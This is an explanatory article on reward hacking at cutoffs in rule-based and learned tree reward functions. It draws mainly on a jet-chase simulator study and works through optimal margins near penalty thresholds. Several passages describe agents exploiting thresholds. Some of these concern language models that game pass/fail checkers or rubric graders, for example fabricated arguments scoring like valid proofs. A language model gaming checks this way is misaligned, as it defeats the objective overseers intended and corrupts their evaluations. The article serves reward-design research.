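# Threshold and boundary exploits in tree-structured and rule-based reward functions

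## Rewards built from rules and cutoffs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical score called the reward. Engineers often build the reward from rules with cutoffs. For example, a simulated aircraft loses 100 points for every second it spends below a safe altitude, or a piece of code earns a point if it passes its tests. Such a reward stays the same across a range of situations and changes abruptly at the edge of the range. Agents sometimes exploit this by doing just enough to get past an edge, or by staying inside a range that gives a high reward for behaviour the designer didn't intend.

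### Reward and true objective

At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for an aircraft, its position, attitude and speed) and takes an action, after which the surroundings pass into a new state. A policy is the agent's method of choosing actions: a function from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. The reward function attaches a number $r_t$ to every step, and the return of a trajectory is the sum

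$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy $\pi$, written $J(\pi)$, is the return it earns on average. Training is a search for policies with a high $J$.

All this assumes that a single number per step can express a goal. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, present this assumption as the "reward hypothesis". In wording they credit to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, it states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Even if that is right, a designer still has to find the reward that fits the goal, and the reward in the code is usually an approximation. The true objective is what the designer wants, and reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that does badly on that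 objective.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal test. Let $J_1$ be the value of a policy under the true reward and $J_2$ its value under the reward actually in use. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) < J_2(\pi'),$$

so that a switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the reward and makes the outcome worse. Their example is a household robot. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, and the owner, skipping the details, pays 1 for any clean room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then earns 2 while cleaning the kitchen alone earns 1, although the true worths are 2.5 and 3. Had the kitchen been worth only 2, the same flat payment would have done no harm. Whether it is safe to pay one price for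 unequal things depends on how unequal they are.

Under this strict definition, one bad pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never find that pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are allowed, every reward is hackable except in trivial cases, such as when it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Their result does not establish which hacks are possible for a particular shape of reward, or how easily a learner finds them.

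### One function, two notations

Take two features of an aerial chase: the altitude of the pursuing aircraft and its distance from the aircraft ahead. A designer writes these rules, with numbers invented for illustration:

- If altitude is below 50, the reward is −100.
- If altitude is at least 50 and distance is below 40, the reward is −10.
- If altitude is at least 50 and distance is at least 40, the reward is −50.

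A decision tree for the same reward begins with the test "altitude is at least 50". A situation that fails this test ends at an endpoint with the value −100. A situation that passes goes on to the test "distance is at least 40" and ends at −50 or −10, depending on the result. On a graph with distance on the horizontal axis and altitude on the vertical axis, the tree draws a horizontal line across the whole graph at altitude 50 and a vertical line up from it at distance 40. These lines divide the graph into three rectangles, each with a single reward value.

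| Altitude | Distance | Region | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | high and far | −50 |
| 300 | 25 | high and near | −10 |
| 51 | 39 | high and near | −10 |
| 49 | 39 | low | −100 |

Between the second and third rows, the aircraft drops 249 units and falls back by 14, but the reward stays the same. If the aircraft drops two more units, the reward falls by 90 points.

Each rectangle is a leaf: the set of situations that pass the same series of tests and so receive the same reward. The values 50 and 40 are cutoffs, and the difference in reward between the two sides of a cutoff is its jump. A test on one feature at a time is an axis-aligned split, because the boundary it draws runs parallel to an axis. A reward that is flat inside every region and changes only at cutoffs is piecewise-constant. In symbols,

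$$R(x) = \sum_{l} r_l\,[x \in L_l],$$

where $x$ is the list of feature values, $L_l$ is a leaf, $r_l$ is its reward, and the square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false.

To get from a tree to rules, follow each path from the top to a leaf and join the tests along the way with "and". Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, point out that any reward tree has such a textual form. The way back is to test the conditions of the rules one after another, and it works exactly as long as each condition compares one feature with a number. (A condition such as "altitude is below twice the speed" draws a slanted boundary, which axis-aligned splits can only imitate with a staircase.)

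The two notations can differ a good deal in length. Bewley and Lecue built a small maze called FoodLava, in which a position with coordinates $x$ and $y$ earns 1 if both are at least 8 (the food), −1 if $x$ is at most 3 (the lava), and 0 otherwise. The rule has three cases, but a tree needs four leaves because the "otherwise" region is L-shaped and must be split into two rectangles. Trees grow faster when penalties add up, since $k$ penalties on different features can produce up to $2^k$ combinations. A designer who adds one more bracketed term may therefore double the number of regions without listing them.

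### The Chase reward

The running example comes from Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, who gave agents three tasks in a simple jet simulator. In the one called Chase, the agent pilots a jet behind a second jet on an erratic path for 20 timesteps of about a second each. The reward at each step is

$$r = -|d - 20| - 10\,\lambda - 5\,\rho - 100\,[h < 50].$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the jets, $\lambda$ is the line-of-sight error (the angle between the agent's nose and the line to the other jet), $\rho$ is the size of the agent's roll angle, and $h$ is its altitude. The best possible reward is zero, which the agent earns by flying upright at an altitude of at least 50 and pointing at the other jet from exactly 20 units away.

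Only the last term of the Chase reward is a cutoff, where the reward jumps by 100 points. The other terms change gradually, so a little more roll lowers the reward only a little. The distance term has a corner at 20, where getting closer starts to lower the reward instead of raising it, but the reward doesn't jump there.

With the other terms held at zero, an aircraft receives −100 at altitude 49 and 0 at 50, 51 or 5,000. Altitude appears nowhere else in the formula, so above the cutoff it affects the reward only through distance and angle. The penalty is severe, equal to that for a distance error of 100 units, and it applies at every step, so an episode spent entirely below the cutoff loses 2,000. An agent would still score higher by flying below the cutoff if doing so gained it more elsewhere than the penalty took away.

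Bewley and colleagues used this formula as the true objective. A program with access to it stood in for a human judge and picked the better of two trajectories. An agent that skims along at altitude 51 therefore does well by the experiment's standard, but the formula cannot show whether a pilot would be happy with it. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023), a follow-up with the same formula, describes it as one of many equally reasonable choices, even though they had spent several hours developing it.

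### Where cutoffs come from

The plainest source of cutoffs is hand-written bracketed terms, which apply only when a condition holds. The landing task in the same simulator has four: a penalty of 1 for any step that increases the horizontal distance to the runway, 2 for any gain in height, 1 for being more than 10 units off the centreline, and 10 for an altitude below 0.6, which means touching the ground too early. The height penalty is the same for a slight climb as for a steep one. In RoboCar, a driving task by Bewley and Lecue, the bracketed term is a bonus of 1 for each step the car spends within a radius of 2 from its goal, added to a penalty that grows smoothly with distance.

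Success tests are cutoffs too. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey how developers train language models against checkers that pass or fail an answer, such as unit tests for code or programs that check the final answer to a math problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a finer-grained version, in which a grading model marks each criterion of a rubric 0 or 1 and the reward is a weighted combination of the marks. Ten criteria allow at most 1,024 combinations of marks, however many answers the model being trained can write, and an answer that barely meets a criterion earns the same mark as one that meets it by a wide margin.

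Conditions that end an episode are easier to overlook because they have no number attached. LunarLander, a standard test problem in which a craft must touch down gently on a pad, gives a one-off reward of 100 for a landing and deducts 100 for a crash or for drifting out of bounds. By default, each of these events also ends the episode, so the agent collects no further rewards or penalties. If the agent is losing 3 points a step with 20 steps to go, ending the episode now avoids a loss of 60 points. Bewley and colleagues note that, in general, negative rewards give an agent a reason to end an episode early and positive ones a reason to prolong it. They made every learned reward negative in the landing task, where an ending usually meant success. In Chase, episodes have a fixed length, so the sign of the reward has no such effect. Bewley and Lecue instead switched off LunarLander's early endings.

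Cutoffs can also be learned from data. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the reward tree of Bewley and Lecue among the interpretable forms of reward. Each internal node tests a state and action, and each leaf returns a reward. An algorithm fits the cutoffs and leaf values to preference labels, which are judgements that one of two trajectories is better than the other. The resulting tree is piecewise constant, so any slope in the judge's standard becomes a series of steps. One tree that Bewley and colleagues learned for Chase had 17 leaves and reproduced the altitude cutoff. The judge's formula favoured a distance of 20, but the tree's lowest distance cutoff was 43.3, so none of its distance tests could distinguish 20 from 40.

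### Why designers accept the steps

The usual alternative to a learned reward tree is a neural network, and nobody can tell what the agent is after by reading the network's thousands of parameters. Bewley and colleagues consider an opaque reward worse than an opaque policy, because people then cannot inspect even the objective. A tree with 17 leaves fits on a page, so before any aircraft flies, a reviewer can find the altitude cutoff and see that it is 50.

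The tree also makes it possible to explain individual rewards. For one episode, the researchers printed the active rules step by step, laid out like a nested program. The reward rose slowly over 16 timesteps as the jet closed in, then dropped sharply when the jet sank below 50. They could also trace the low reward in that region back to the data, which can't be done in a comparable way with a neural network's output. The region contained 30 timesteps from four trajectories. In 49 labels, the judge had compared a trajectory that passed through the region with one that visited the neighbouring leaf, and had always preferred the trajectory that stayed out of the region.

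*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) says that structured rewards are easier to verify in settings where someone may try to manipulate them. For policies rather than rewards, *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls decision trees "arguably the easiest to verify" of the intelligible forms.

Making a reward easier to read can make agents perform worse. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* warns that a simplified reward may lose the detailed feedback an agent needs to learn efficiently. Bewley and colleagues measured how far agents fell short of those trained directly on the judge's formula, as a fraction of a random policy's shortfall. In the landing task, the median was 5.0% with trees and 1.4% with neural networks; in a formation-flying task, it was 12% with trees and zero with neural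 networks. A designer in a safety-critical field might well accept these modest losses. However, the demonstrations of checking and tracing make trees look somewhat better than they would with a human judge, because the researchers could compare the tree with a known formula, which a human judge doesn't provide.

An agent can still exploit a cutoff that is easy to read. It may settle just past the cutoff, with little or no margin. In Chase, nothing in the formula rewards the margin itself, and Bewley and colleagues report agents flying "narrowly above" the altitude limit.

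The other failure happens away from the edge, when an agent stays inside a high-reward region and behaves in a way nobody anticipated. In one FoodLava run, the leaf with the highest reward extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped inside the leaf without reaching the food. Skalse and colleagues give an abstract example in which a step function replaces a bell-shaped true reward. Suppose an agent stands where the true reward is 0.4, and a risky move would take it with equal probability to a place where the true reward is 0.1 or to one where it is 1. The move has an average true reward of 0.55, so the agent should take it. But if the step function assigns 1 to the starting place, 0 to the worse destination and 1 to the better one, staying yields 1 and moving yields an average of 0.5. Wang and colleagues describe the counterpart in language models, where a flawed checker can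 give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. As long as both fall in the same region, the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the proof, and the fabrication may take less work.

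## How a learned tree gets its cutoffs and values

In a learned reward tree, an algorithm picks every cutoff and value, as a designer would for a hand-written reward, using preference labels and the trajectories the agent has produced so far. Bewley and Lecue published the original method, and Bewley and colleagues revised it for the aircraft tasks. Both versions estimate a return for each whole trajectory, divide that return among the leaves, add splits one at a time and then remove those that contribute too little.

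Both versions of the method fit the tree in stages because its cutoffs are hard to train by gradient descent. Gradient descent, which is how neural networks learn, nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. A small change to a cutoff usually leaves the error the same, because the error changes only when the cutoff passes a data point. Each stage has its own simpler goal, and its mistakes carry over to the next.

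### From labels to returns

Bewley and Lecue surveyed 62 people, who each watched ten pairs of looping videos per task and rated each pair from 0 to 10. The researchers converted each rating into a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that one trajectory was better. In the aircraft tasks, the program standing in for the judge supplied 1,000 labels on 200 trajectories and indicated only which trajectory in each pair was better. A losing trajectory got the same label whether it had spent the whole episode below the altitude limit or rolled slightly too much.

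The algorithm then gives every trajectory an estimated return $g$, chosen so that trajectories the judge preferred tend to have higher numbers. Bewley and Lecue used a model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which a 0.9 probability of preference corresponds to a gap of 1.28 standard deviations. A least-squares fit finds the returns whose differences best match all the gaps. The revision uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is more common in this field:

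$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,g_A - g_B}}.$$

If $B$ leads by 1 in estimated return, the judge prefers it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3, 95% of the time. Bewley and Lecue had tried this model but dropped it because a few trajectories got estimated returns several orders of magnitude above the rest, and a single wrong label could change the ranking. Bewley and colleagues later fitted the model with a different algorithm, rescaled the result, and found that the choice of model made little difference.

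Labels don't determine the scale of the returns, so the revision sets it by convention, making the standard deviation of the returns equal to the average length of a trajectory. When the judge never errs, even the spacing of the returns is partly arbitrary, because the labels never contradict one another. Wider gaps then always fit the labels slightly better, and the spacing depends on when the fitting stops. The judge's altitude penalty of 100 points therefore doesn't reappear in the tree as 100 points, and the size of a jump in a learned tree is a poor guide to how much harm lies on the wrong side of the cutoff.

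### From returns to leaf values

Let $T_i$ be the number of steps in trajectory $i$, and $n_{il}$ the number of those steps that fall in leaf $l$. The value of the leaf is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i (g_i/T_i)\, n_{il}}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$

Every step carries an equal share of its trajectory's return, and the leaf's value is the average share of the steps inside it. Suppose trajectory A has a return of 10, trajectory B has a return of 0, and both last 10 steps. Each step of A carries 1 and each step of B carries 0. A split might divide the steps like this:

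| | Steps from A | Steps from B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| One new leaf | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Its sibling | 4 | 8 | 0.33 |

Adding up the leaf values along each trajectory gives A a predicted return of 5.83 and B one of 4.17. This correctly ranks A above B, but the gap shrinks from 10 to about 1.7 because each leaf contains steps from both trajectories.

Equal shares are a crude assumption. Bewley and Lecue defended it by arguing that a label on a whole trajectory doesn't show which steps earned it. They had tried solving for the leaf values directly by regression, but this gave extreme rewards to leaves that only an unusually good or bad trajectory had visited, even if it spent only one step there. They also tried TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating video-game players from team results, treating leaves as players and trajectories as teams. Its values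 looked plausible, but rerunning it for every cutoff they considered would have taken far too long.

### Choosing and removing splits

The algorithm starts with a single leaf that covers everything. It repeatedly tries splitting each leaf on every feature at every candidate cutoff, and keeps the best split. In Chase, 200 trajectories of 20 steps contain at most 4,000 distinct values per feature, so 30 features have at most about 120,000 candidate cutoffs in total.

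Bewley and Lecue scored a split by variance, as standard regression trees do. They summed the squared differences between the share each step carries and the value of its leaf. In the example above, the split reduces this total from 5 to 4.17. The shares come from estimated returns, and a tree can match those estimates closely and still get labels wrong, so Bewley and colleagues also tried the more direct criterion of counting the labels the tree mispredicts. With a single leaf, A and B both have a predicted return of 5, and a tie counts as a misprediction. After the split, the tree predicts the label correctly.

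However, counting mispredictions doesn't determine exactly where a cutoff should go. If the split had put 6 steps of A and 5 of B in one leaf, the predicted returns would have been 5.05 and 4.95, and the predicted label would still have been correct. With only these two trajectories, any cutoff that gives them unequal numbers of steps in a leaf does equally well by this measure. To place the cutoff precisely, the algorithm needs other comparisons whose predicted outcomes depend on where the cutoff is.

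The tree stops growing at 100 leaves, or earlier if no single split reduces the number of mispredictions. This can miss a pair of splits that would help only in combination, and Bewley and colleagues list growing the tree one split at a time as something to improve. Pruning then merges leaves pair by pair until one remains, and keeps the tree from this sequence with the lowest total of error plus a penalty of 0.005 per leaf. If the error is a share of all labels, as in the paper's graphs, a leaf has to correct about five labels in 1,000 to be kept. Bewley and Lecue found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to this penalty. In one FoodLava run, pruning left nine leaves, although four can represent the true reward.

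The agent trains on the pruned tree and produces new trajectories, the judge compares some of them with older ones, and the algorithm updates the tree. The original method continued from the existing tree, which locked in poor early splits. The revised method regrows the tree from a single leaf after every episode.

### Trees against neural networks

Bewley and colleagues compared both split criteria with neural networks on the three aircraft tasks, running each combination ten times. They again measured the regret ratio, which is a policy's shortfall as a fraction of a random policy's. The table gives the median as a percentage, with the best of the ten runs in brackets, and lower values are better.

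| Task | Neural network | Tree, fewest mispredictions | Tree, least variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow (formation flying) | 0.0 (−1.0) | 12.0 (5.7) | 28.4 (15.8) |
| Chase | −3.0 (−5.1) | 4.0 (−1.1) | 12.6 (6.5) |
| Land | 1.4 (−3.0) | 5.0 (1.1) | 6.2 (1.0) |

A negative ratio means that agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on the judge's formula than agents trained on the formula itself. The researchers suggest that a learned reward may guide the agent better along the way. Counting mispredictions gave a lower median than variance on every task, with the largest difference in Follow.

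The gap between the better tree and the neural network shrinks from 12 points in Follow to 7 in Chase and 3.6 in Land. The judge's formula for Follow is a plain weighted sum with no cutoffs, which a tree can only approximate with steps, while the other two formulas have more terms and more jumps. Bewley and colleagues read this as a sign that trees catch up as the true reward becomes less smooth, but they ask for further experiments, and the tasks differ in other ways too. The trees' performance also didn't drop much with a quarter of the labels, or with a judge who erred in up to about 20% of comparisons.

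In Follow and Land, these trees predicted the judge's labels more accurately than the neural networks did, yet the agents trained with the trees flew worse. A designer who compared only their accuracy on the labels would have chosen the wrong reward. The labels cover trajectories the agent has already flown, but training sends it wherever the reward is highest.

### Faults that come with the procedure

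The revised method considers only the midpoints between neighbouring observed values as cutoffs. Suppose the agent has flown at altitudes 44 and 52 but nowhere in between, and the judge's limit is 50. The nearest available cutoff is 48, so the tree gives altitudes 48 and 49 the reward for safe flight. Bewley and Lecue placed cutoffs on the observed values themselves, with tests of the form "at least". That would put the altitude cutoff at 52, which is stricter than the judge's limit. But when low values are better, the same rule is too lenient. If the observed distances are 18 and 26 and the judge's limit is 20, the "near" leaf covers every distance below 26.

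With plenty of data around the cutoff, these errors can be tiny. In a successful FoodLava run, Bewley and Lecue got a food region starting at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically, while the true corner is at 8 and 8. The error is larger in the Chase tree, the best of the ten runs by regret ratio, whose lowest distance cutoff is 43.3 instead of near 20. Bewley and colleagues suspect that too few labels depended on the difference between being close and being at the right distance, and suggest choosing comparisons more deliberately. The judge's formula deducts 20 points at distance zero, where the two jets collide, nothing at 20, and 23 just below the 43.3 cutoff, but the tree's distance tests don't distinguish between these distances.

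A tree's outermost leaves have no outer limit, because a split divides a region in two without closing it off. A leaf for "altitude at least 50" therefore covers every altitude from 50 up. If no trajectory went above 1,000, the leaf's value comes entirely from lower flight, but an aircraft at 40,000 receives it too. A leaf's value also applies to any empty corner inside the leaf, even though the judge has never compared a trajectory that went there.

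Even where there is data, a leaf's value is an average, and the average can hide bad states. Across all the timesteps in the Chase data, the tree's reward correlated at 0.903 with the judge's. But leaf 16, one of the higher-reward leaves, contained several states that the judge's formula scored far below the rest. Bewley and colleagues think a better tree would have split that leaf again, perhaps at altitude 50.

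Another leaf, number 13, is based on a single timestep. That timestep came from the eighth best of the 200 trajectories, so the leaf formula gives it that trajectory's high average reward. But the jets were more than 73 units apart at that moment, for which the judge's formula deducts over 53 points. Every other state that passes the same tests now receives the same high reward. The published algorithm sets no minimum number of steps for a leaf, so a leaf like this one has no other steps to average out the error.

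The same thing happens on a larger scale when a whole class of states tends to accompany success. Researchers call this causal confusion. With the survey labels for FoodLava, the algorithm gave a high reward to the entire upper third of the maze, since most trajectories that got that far went on to reach the food. In RoboCar, the car always starts facing right, and most successful drives in the data went roughly straight ahead, so the learned tree penalised leaving a narrow band around the starting line, wherever the goal was.

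The RoboCar tree also contained a stranger rule. When the car was inside that band and more than 5.84 units from the goal, it received a positive reward for pointing at least about 123 degrees away from the goal and a negative one otherwise. Bewley and Lecue traced this to the obstacles. Successful cars often turned away from the goal to get around one, while many unsuccessful cars drove straight at the goal and got stuck for the rest of the episode. A split on the feature that records contact with an obstacle would have captured this difference directly, but the algorithm didn't make one. The researchers could find and explain the rule because the tree is readable, but they did so only after training agents on it.

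Labels with more information might help here. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), the judge gives a reason with each preference. The method doesn't use trees, but the idea would suit RoboCar, where a reason like "it hit the obstacle" points to the right feature, which a preference alone doesn't do.

### Tree-based preference models since 2025

Recent work has changed how trees learn from comparisons, mostly for single items instead of trajectories. *DT-PBO* (2025) is a method for finding a person's favourite option with as few questions as possible. It needs no estimated returns, because it scores each candidate split directly on the comparisons:

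$$S = \frac{|n_+ - n_-|}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons in the region, $n_+$ counts those with the winner at or above the cutoff and the loser below it, and $n_-$ counts the reverse. If 7 of 10 comparisons count toward $n_+$, 1 counts toward $n_-$ and 2 have both items on the same side of the cutoff, the score is 0.6. Pairs that a split separates are not used to choose later splits, so the data run out as the tree grows. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) points out that this keeps trees small without pruning.

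It also means that the lower splits rest on few comparisons. *DT-PBO* gives an upper bound of $2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$ on the chance that a given split's score, estimated from $N$ comparisons, is off by $\varepsilon$ or more. For an error of 0.2, the bound is less than 1 in 10,000 with 500 comparisons, but 74% with 50, which is too loose to guarantee much.

The clearest improvement is in how *DT-PBO* handles leaves with little data. It fits all the leaf values together, initially assuming that each is near zero, and estimates an uncertainty for each. A leaf with few comparisons keeps a value close to zero and a wide uncertainty, which the method uses to choose the next question. Bewley and Lecue also computed a variance for each leaf, but theirs measured the spread of the shares inside it. That spread is exactly zero for a leaf with one timestep, so its value would look like the most certain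 in the tree even though it is the least reliable.

On eight benchmark functions, *DT-PBO* found good options about as quickly as Gaussian processes, which are the usual model for this job but much harder to read. It did particularly well on rugged functions. Quadt and colleagues used the same kind of tree in an evolutionary search over designs with conflicting objectives. Their method was better than two existing ones at finding the decision-maker's favorite solution, but the average quality of its final set was slightly worse. They say their tree narrows the search more cautiously. A broad top leaf is less likely to exclude the best solution, but the tree can't rank the solutions inside it.

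Other recent tree methods lack either fixed limits or a single set of readable rules, and a reward function needs both. Quadt and colleagues describe a 2023 method that trains a tree on the differences between two options' features. The tree can't represent an altitude limit at 50, because it treats altitudes of 51 and 49 the same as 301 and 299, since both pairs differ by 2. A 2025 successor replaces the single tree with a random forest, which averages many trees. The forest provides a measure of uncertainty, but nobody can read it as one set of rules.

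*DT-PBO* still places its cutoffs at midpoints, picks its splits one at a time and gives every option in a leaf the same value, and Quadt and colleagues inherit all three properties. Because the method compares single items, which have no steps, it doesn't have to work out which steps deserve credit. To use it on Chase, a judge would have to compare isolated moments of flight, and a moment when the jet turns away may be part of a good pursuit or a bad one.

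## Where the best policy settles

Any fixed reward function, hand-written or learned, has one or more policies that earn the most reward. Training pushes agents towards these policies, though agents often fall short of them. When the reward is piecewise constant, the best policy depends on how many steps the agent can spend in each leaf and on any other rewards or penalties it receives.

### Ties inside a leaf

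Let $N_l(\pi)$ be the average number of steps that policy $\pi$ spends in leaf $l$, with later steps counting for less if there is a discount. The value of the policy is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_l r_l\,N_l(\pi).$$

The total reward depends only on how many steps the policy spends in each leaf, so two policies with the same counts earn the same total, even if they fly very differently. If the only test is "altitude is at least 50", an aircraft at 51 earns the same reward as one at 5,000.

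Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when two actions are equally good in some state, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one strictly better. The proof adds a small bump to the long-run value of one action, then derives the reward that would produce the new value. If the bump has height $\delta$, the reward changes by at most $(1+\gamma)\delta$ anywhere, which is less than $2\delta$.

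Xu's examples come from language models. If every correct answer earns the same reward, adding a slight penalty on length makes only the shortest correct answers optimal. Developers also commonly penalise a model for departing from its behaviour before training. When policies are otherwise tied, this penalty makes the one closest to the old behaviour the best.

Suppose the aircraft's reward falls by a thousandth of a point per unit of altitude to account for fuel. That is tiny next to a penalty of 100, but nothing else in the reward distinguishes an altitude of 51 from one of 5,000, so the best policy descends to 50 and stops there. If the reward rose by a thousandth of a point per unit instead, the best policy would climb as high as the simulator allowed. In both cases, the agent's reason to go to the edge of the flat region comes from another term in the reward, not from the flat region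 itself, and a designer may not have thought of such terms as related to altitude. In Chase, the distance and line-of-sight terms can reward the agent for descending towards the cutoff whenever the other jet flies low.

If the penalty applied at exactly 50 as well as below it, there would be no best altitude, because 50.01 would score higher than 50.1, 50.001 would score higher than 50.01, and so on.

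### The margin under noise

An aircraft that aims at exactly 50 in turbulent air will be below the cutoff about half the time. It needs a margin, and the best margin depends on how much reward it loses by flying higher and by falling below the cutoff.

Suppose the agent aims at a height $m$ above the cutoff, and its actual height varies around that aim in a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation $s$. Each step below the cutoff costs $J$, the size of the jump. (From here on, $J$ without brackets is this cost, not the value $J(\pi)$ of a policy.) Each unit of height costs $k$. The average cost per step, counting height from the cutoff, is

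$$C(m) = k\,m + J\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that $\Phi(-m/s)$ is the chance of being below the cutoff. Aiming slightly higher adds to the first term at the rate $k$. It reduces the second term at a rate equal to $J$ times the probability density of the aircraft's height at the cutoff. The best margin is where the two rates are equal:

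$$k = \frac{J}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-m^2/(2s^2)}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = s\sqrt{2\ln\frac{J}{k\,s\sqrt{2\pi}}}.$$

In a constructed example, the cutoff is at altitude 50 and a target is on the ground, so the agent loses one point per step for each unit of height ($k = 1$). With $s = 2$ and $J = 100$, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 19.9 and the margin is 4.9. The agent therefore aims at 54.9 and is below the cutoff about 0.7% of the time. The table shows what happens when the penalty or the noise changes.

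| Penalty $J$ | Noise $s$ | Best margin | Time below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6.5 | 0.06% |
| 100 | 4 | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.03% |

Making the penalty ten times larger adds only 1.6 units of margin, while doubling the noise adds 3.7. Even with that extra margin, the noisier agent violates the limit more than twice as often. With very little noise, the agent flies about a third of a unit above the cutoff. An unsteady agent that keeps a comfortable distance from the limit may therefore move closer to it as its control improves.

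Quality engineers know this trade-off as the canning problem. In the version Jordan (2006) describes, a factory pays to scrap or rework any can below the minimum weight and gives away whatever it puts in above the minimum. Aljohani and Moreb's *Minimizing Total Cost For A Gaussian Distributed Filling Production System* derives a closed-form solution for the best average fill when the filling errors are Gaussian. Jordan instead studied errors with a limited range, which can give a different kind of solution.

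If the aircraft's height is uniformly distributed within a distance $w$ of its target, each unit of margin up to $w$ reduces the expected loss from violations by the same amount, $J/(2w)$. If that amount is more than $k$, the agent should take the whole margin $w$, which prevents all violations. For $s = 2$, $w$ is 3.5, so the agent flies closer to the cutoff than under Gaussian noise. Under Gaussian noise some risk always remains, but beyond 4.9 units, the agent loses more reward by flying higher than it would lose from the rare violations this prevents.

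Actual flights in Chase are a poor test of the formula, because a chase needn't go near altitude 50 and an agent that sees itself sinking can correct its height on the next step. In the constructed example, a 0.7% chance of a violation per step gives a 13% chance of at least one violation in 20 steps, if the steps are independent. Bewley and colleagues report that agents trained on their best tree crossed the cutoff in eight of 500 trajectories, or 1.6%.

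Psychologists have tested the same calculation on people, whose hand movements have measurable noise. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* describes an early experiment by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy with a piecewise-constant reward. People had to touch a screen quickly, earning points inside a green circle and losing points inside a red circle that partly overlapped it. The paper reports that people in such studies came close to the best possible aim. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* found that adults in a related task aimed further from the centre of the target when the penalty rose, and that their aim was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

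Ota, Shinya and colleagues (2019) found poorer performance in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*. Their 21 participants scored more the further they reached, up to 100 points at a line 30 cm away, and nothing if they went past it. Even on the second day, after hundreds of attempts, their aim was off by 0.3 to 0.4 cm on average. Some aimed too close to the line and others too far short of it, and most kept the same tendency from one day to the next. Showing them a summary of their own errors every 50 attempts didn't help. So knowing $s$ isn't enough to find the right margin, and an imperfect optimiser can miss it on either side.

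### When crossing pays

The margin formula gives only the best height near the cutoff. It doesn't show whether the agent would do better by ignoring the limit altogether.

In the same example with $J = 10$, the formula gives a margin of about 2.4, with violations 12% of the time and an average loss of 3.6 points per step. But an aircraft flying at altitude 0 gains 50 points from its lower height and loses 10 in penalties. It scores 40 points more than an aircraft exactly at the cutoff with no penalty, so the best policy is to fly at altitude 0 and violate the limit on every step.

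In general, let $D$ be the distance the agent could usefully travel beyond the cutoff. Respecting the cutoff is the better choice if

$$J > kD + k\,m + J\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right).$$

The first term on the right is what the agent would gain by crossing, and the other two are the reward it loses by staying safely on the permitted side. Without noise, the condition is $J > kD$. With $D = 50$ and the noise of the example, the penalty has to exceed about 55. The same comparison, between the jump and the most the agent could gain by crossing, applies to a reward of any other shape. If $J$ is below $ks\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 5 in the example, the logarithm in the margin formula is negative and no height near the cutoff is even locally best.

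The agent will therefore accept a penalty whenever doing so gains it more reward than the penalty takes away. The Chase penalty of 100 looks large enough to prevent this. Descending from 50 to the ground changes the distance to the other jet by at most 50 units, so the distance term alone can't offset the penalty in the same step. A dive could still increase total reward if it gave the agent enough speed to close a large gap in later steps.

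### Time in a leaf, and payment for entering it

Since the agent receives a leaf's value at every step it spends there, it may earn more by staying a long time in a modest leaf than by reaching a much better one late. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent starts in a leaf worth 3 per step. Another leaf is worth 10 per step, but reaching it takes 15 steps that earn nothing. Staying earns 60 and going earns 50. If the journey took 13 steps, going would earn 70.

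In a task with no fixed end, the discount factor determines where the agent settles. A leaf worth 10 that is $t$ steps away is better than an immediate 3 only if $\gamma^t$ is more than 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the leaf can be up to 11 steps away, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ up to 119. Someone who adjusts the discount factor to make training more stable may therefore change where the agent settles without touching the reward function. A short planning horizon has a similar effect. The agents of Bewley and colleagues planned ten steps ahead with no discount, so a leaf 11 steps away did not affect their plans.

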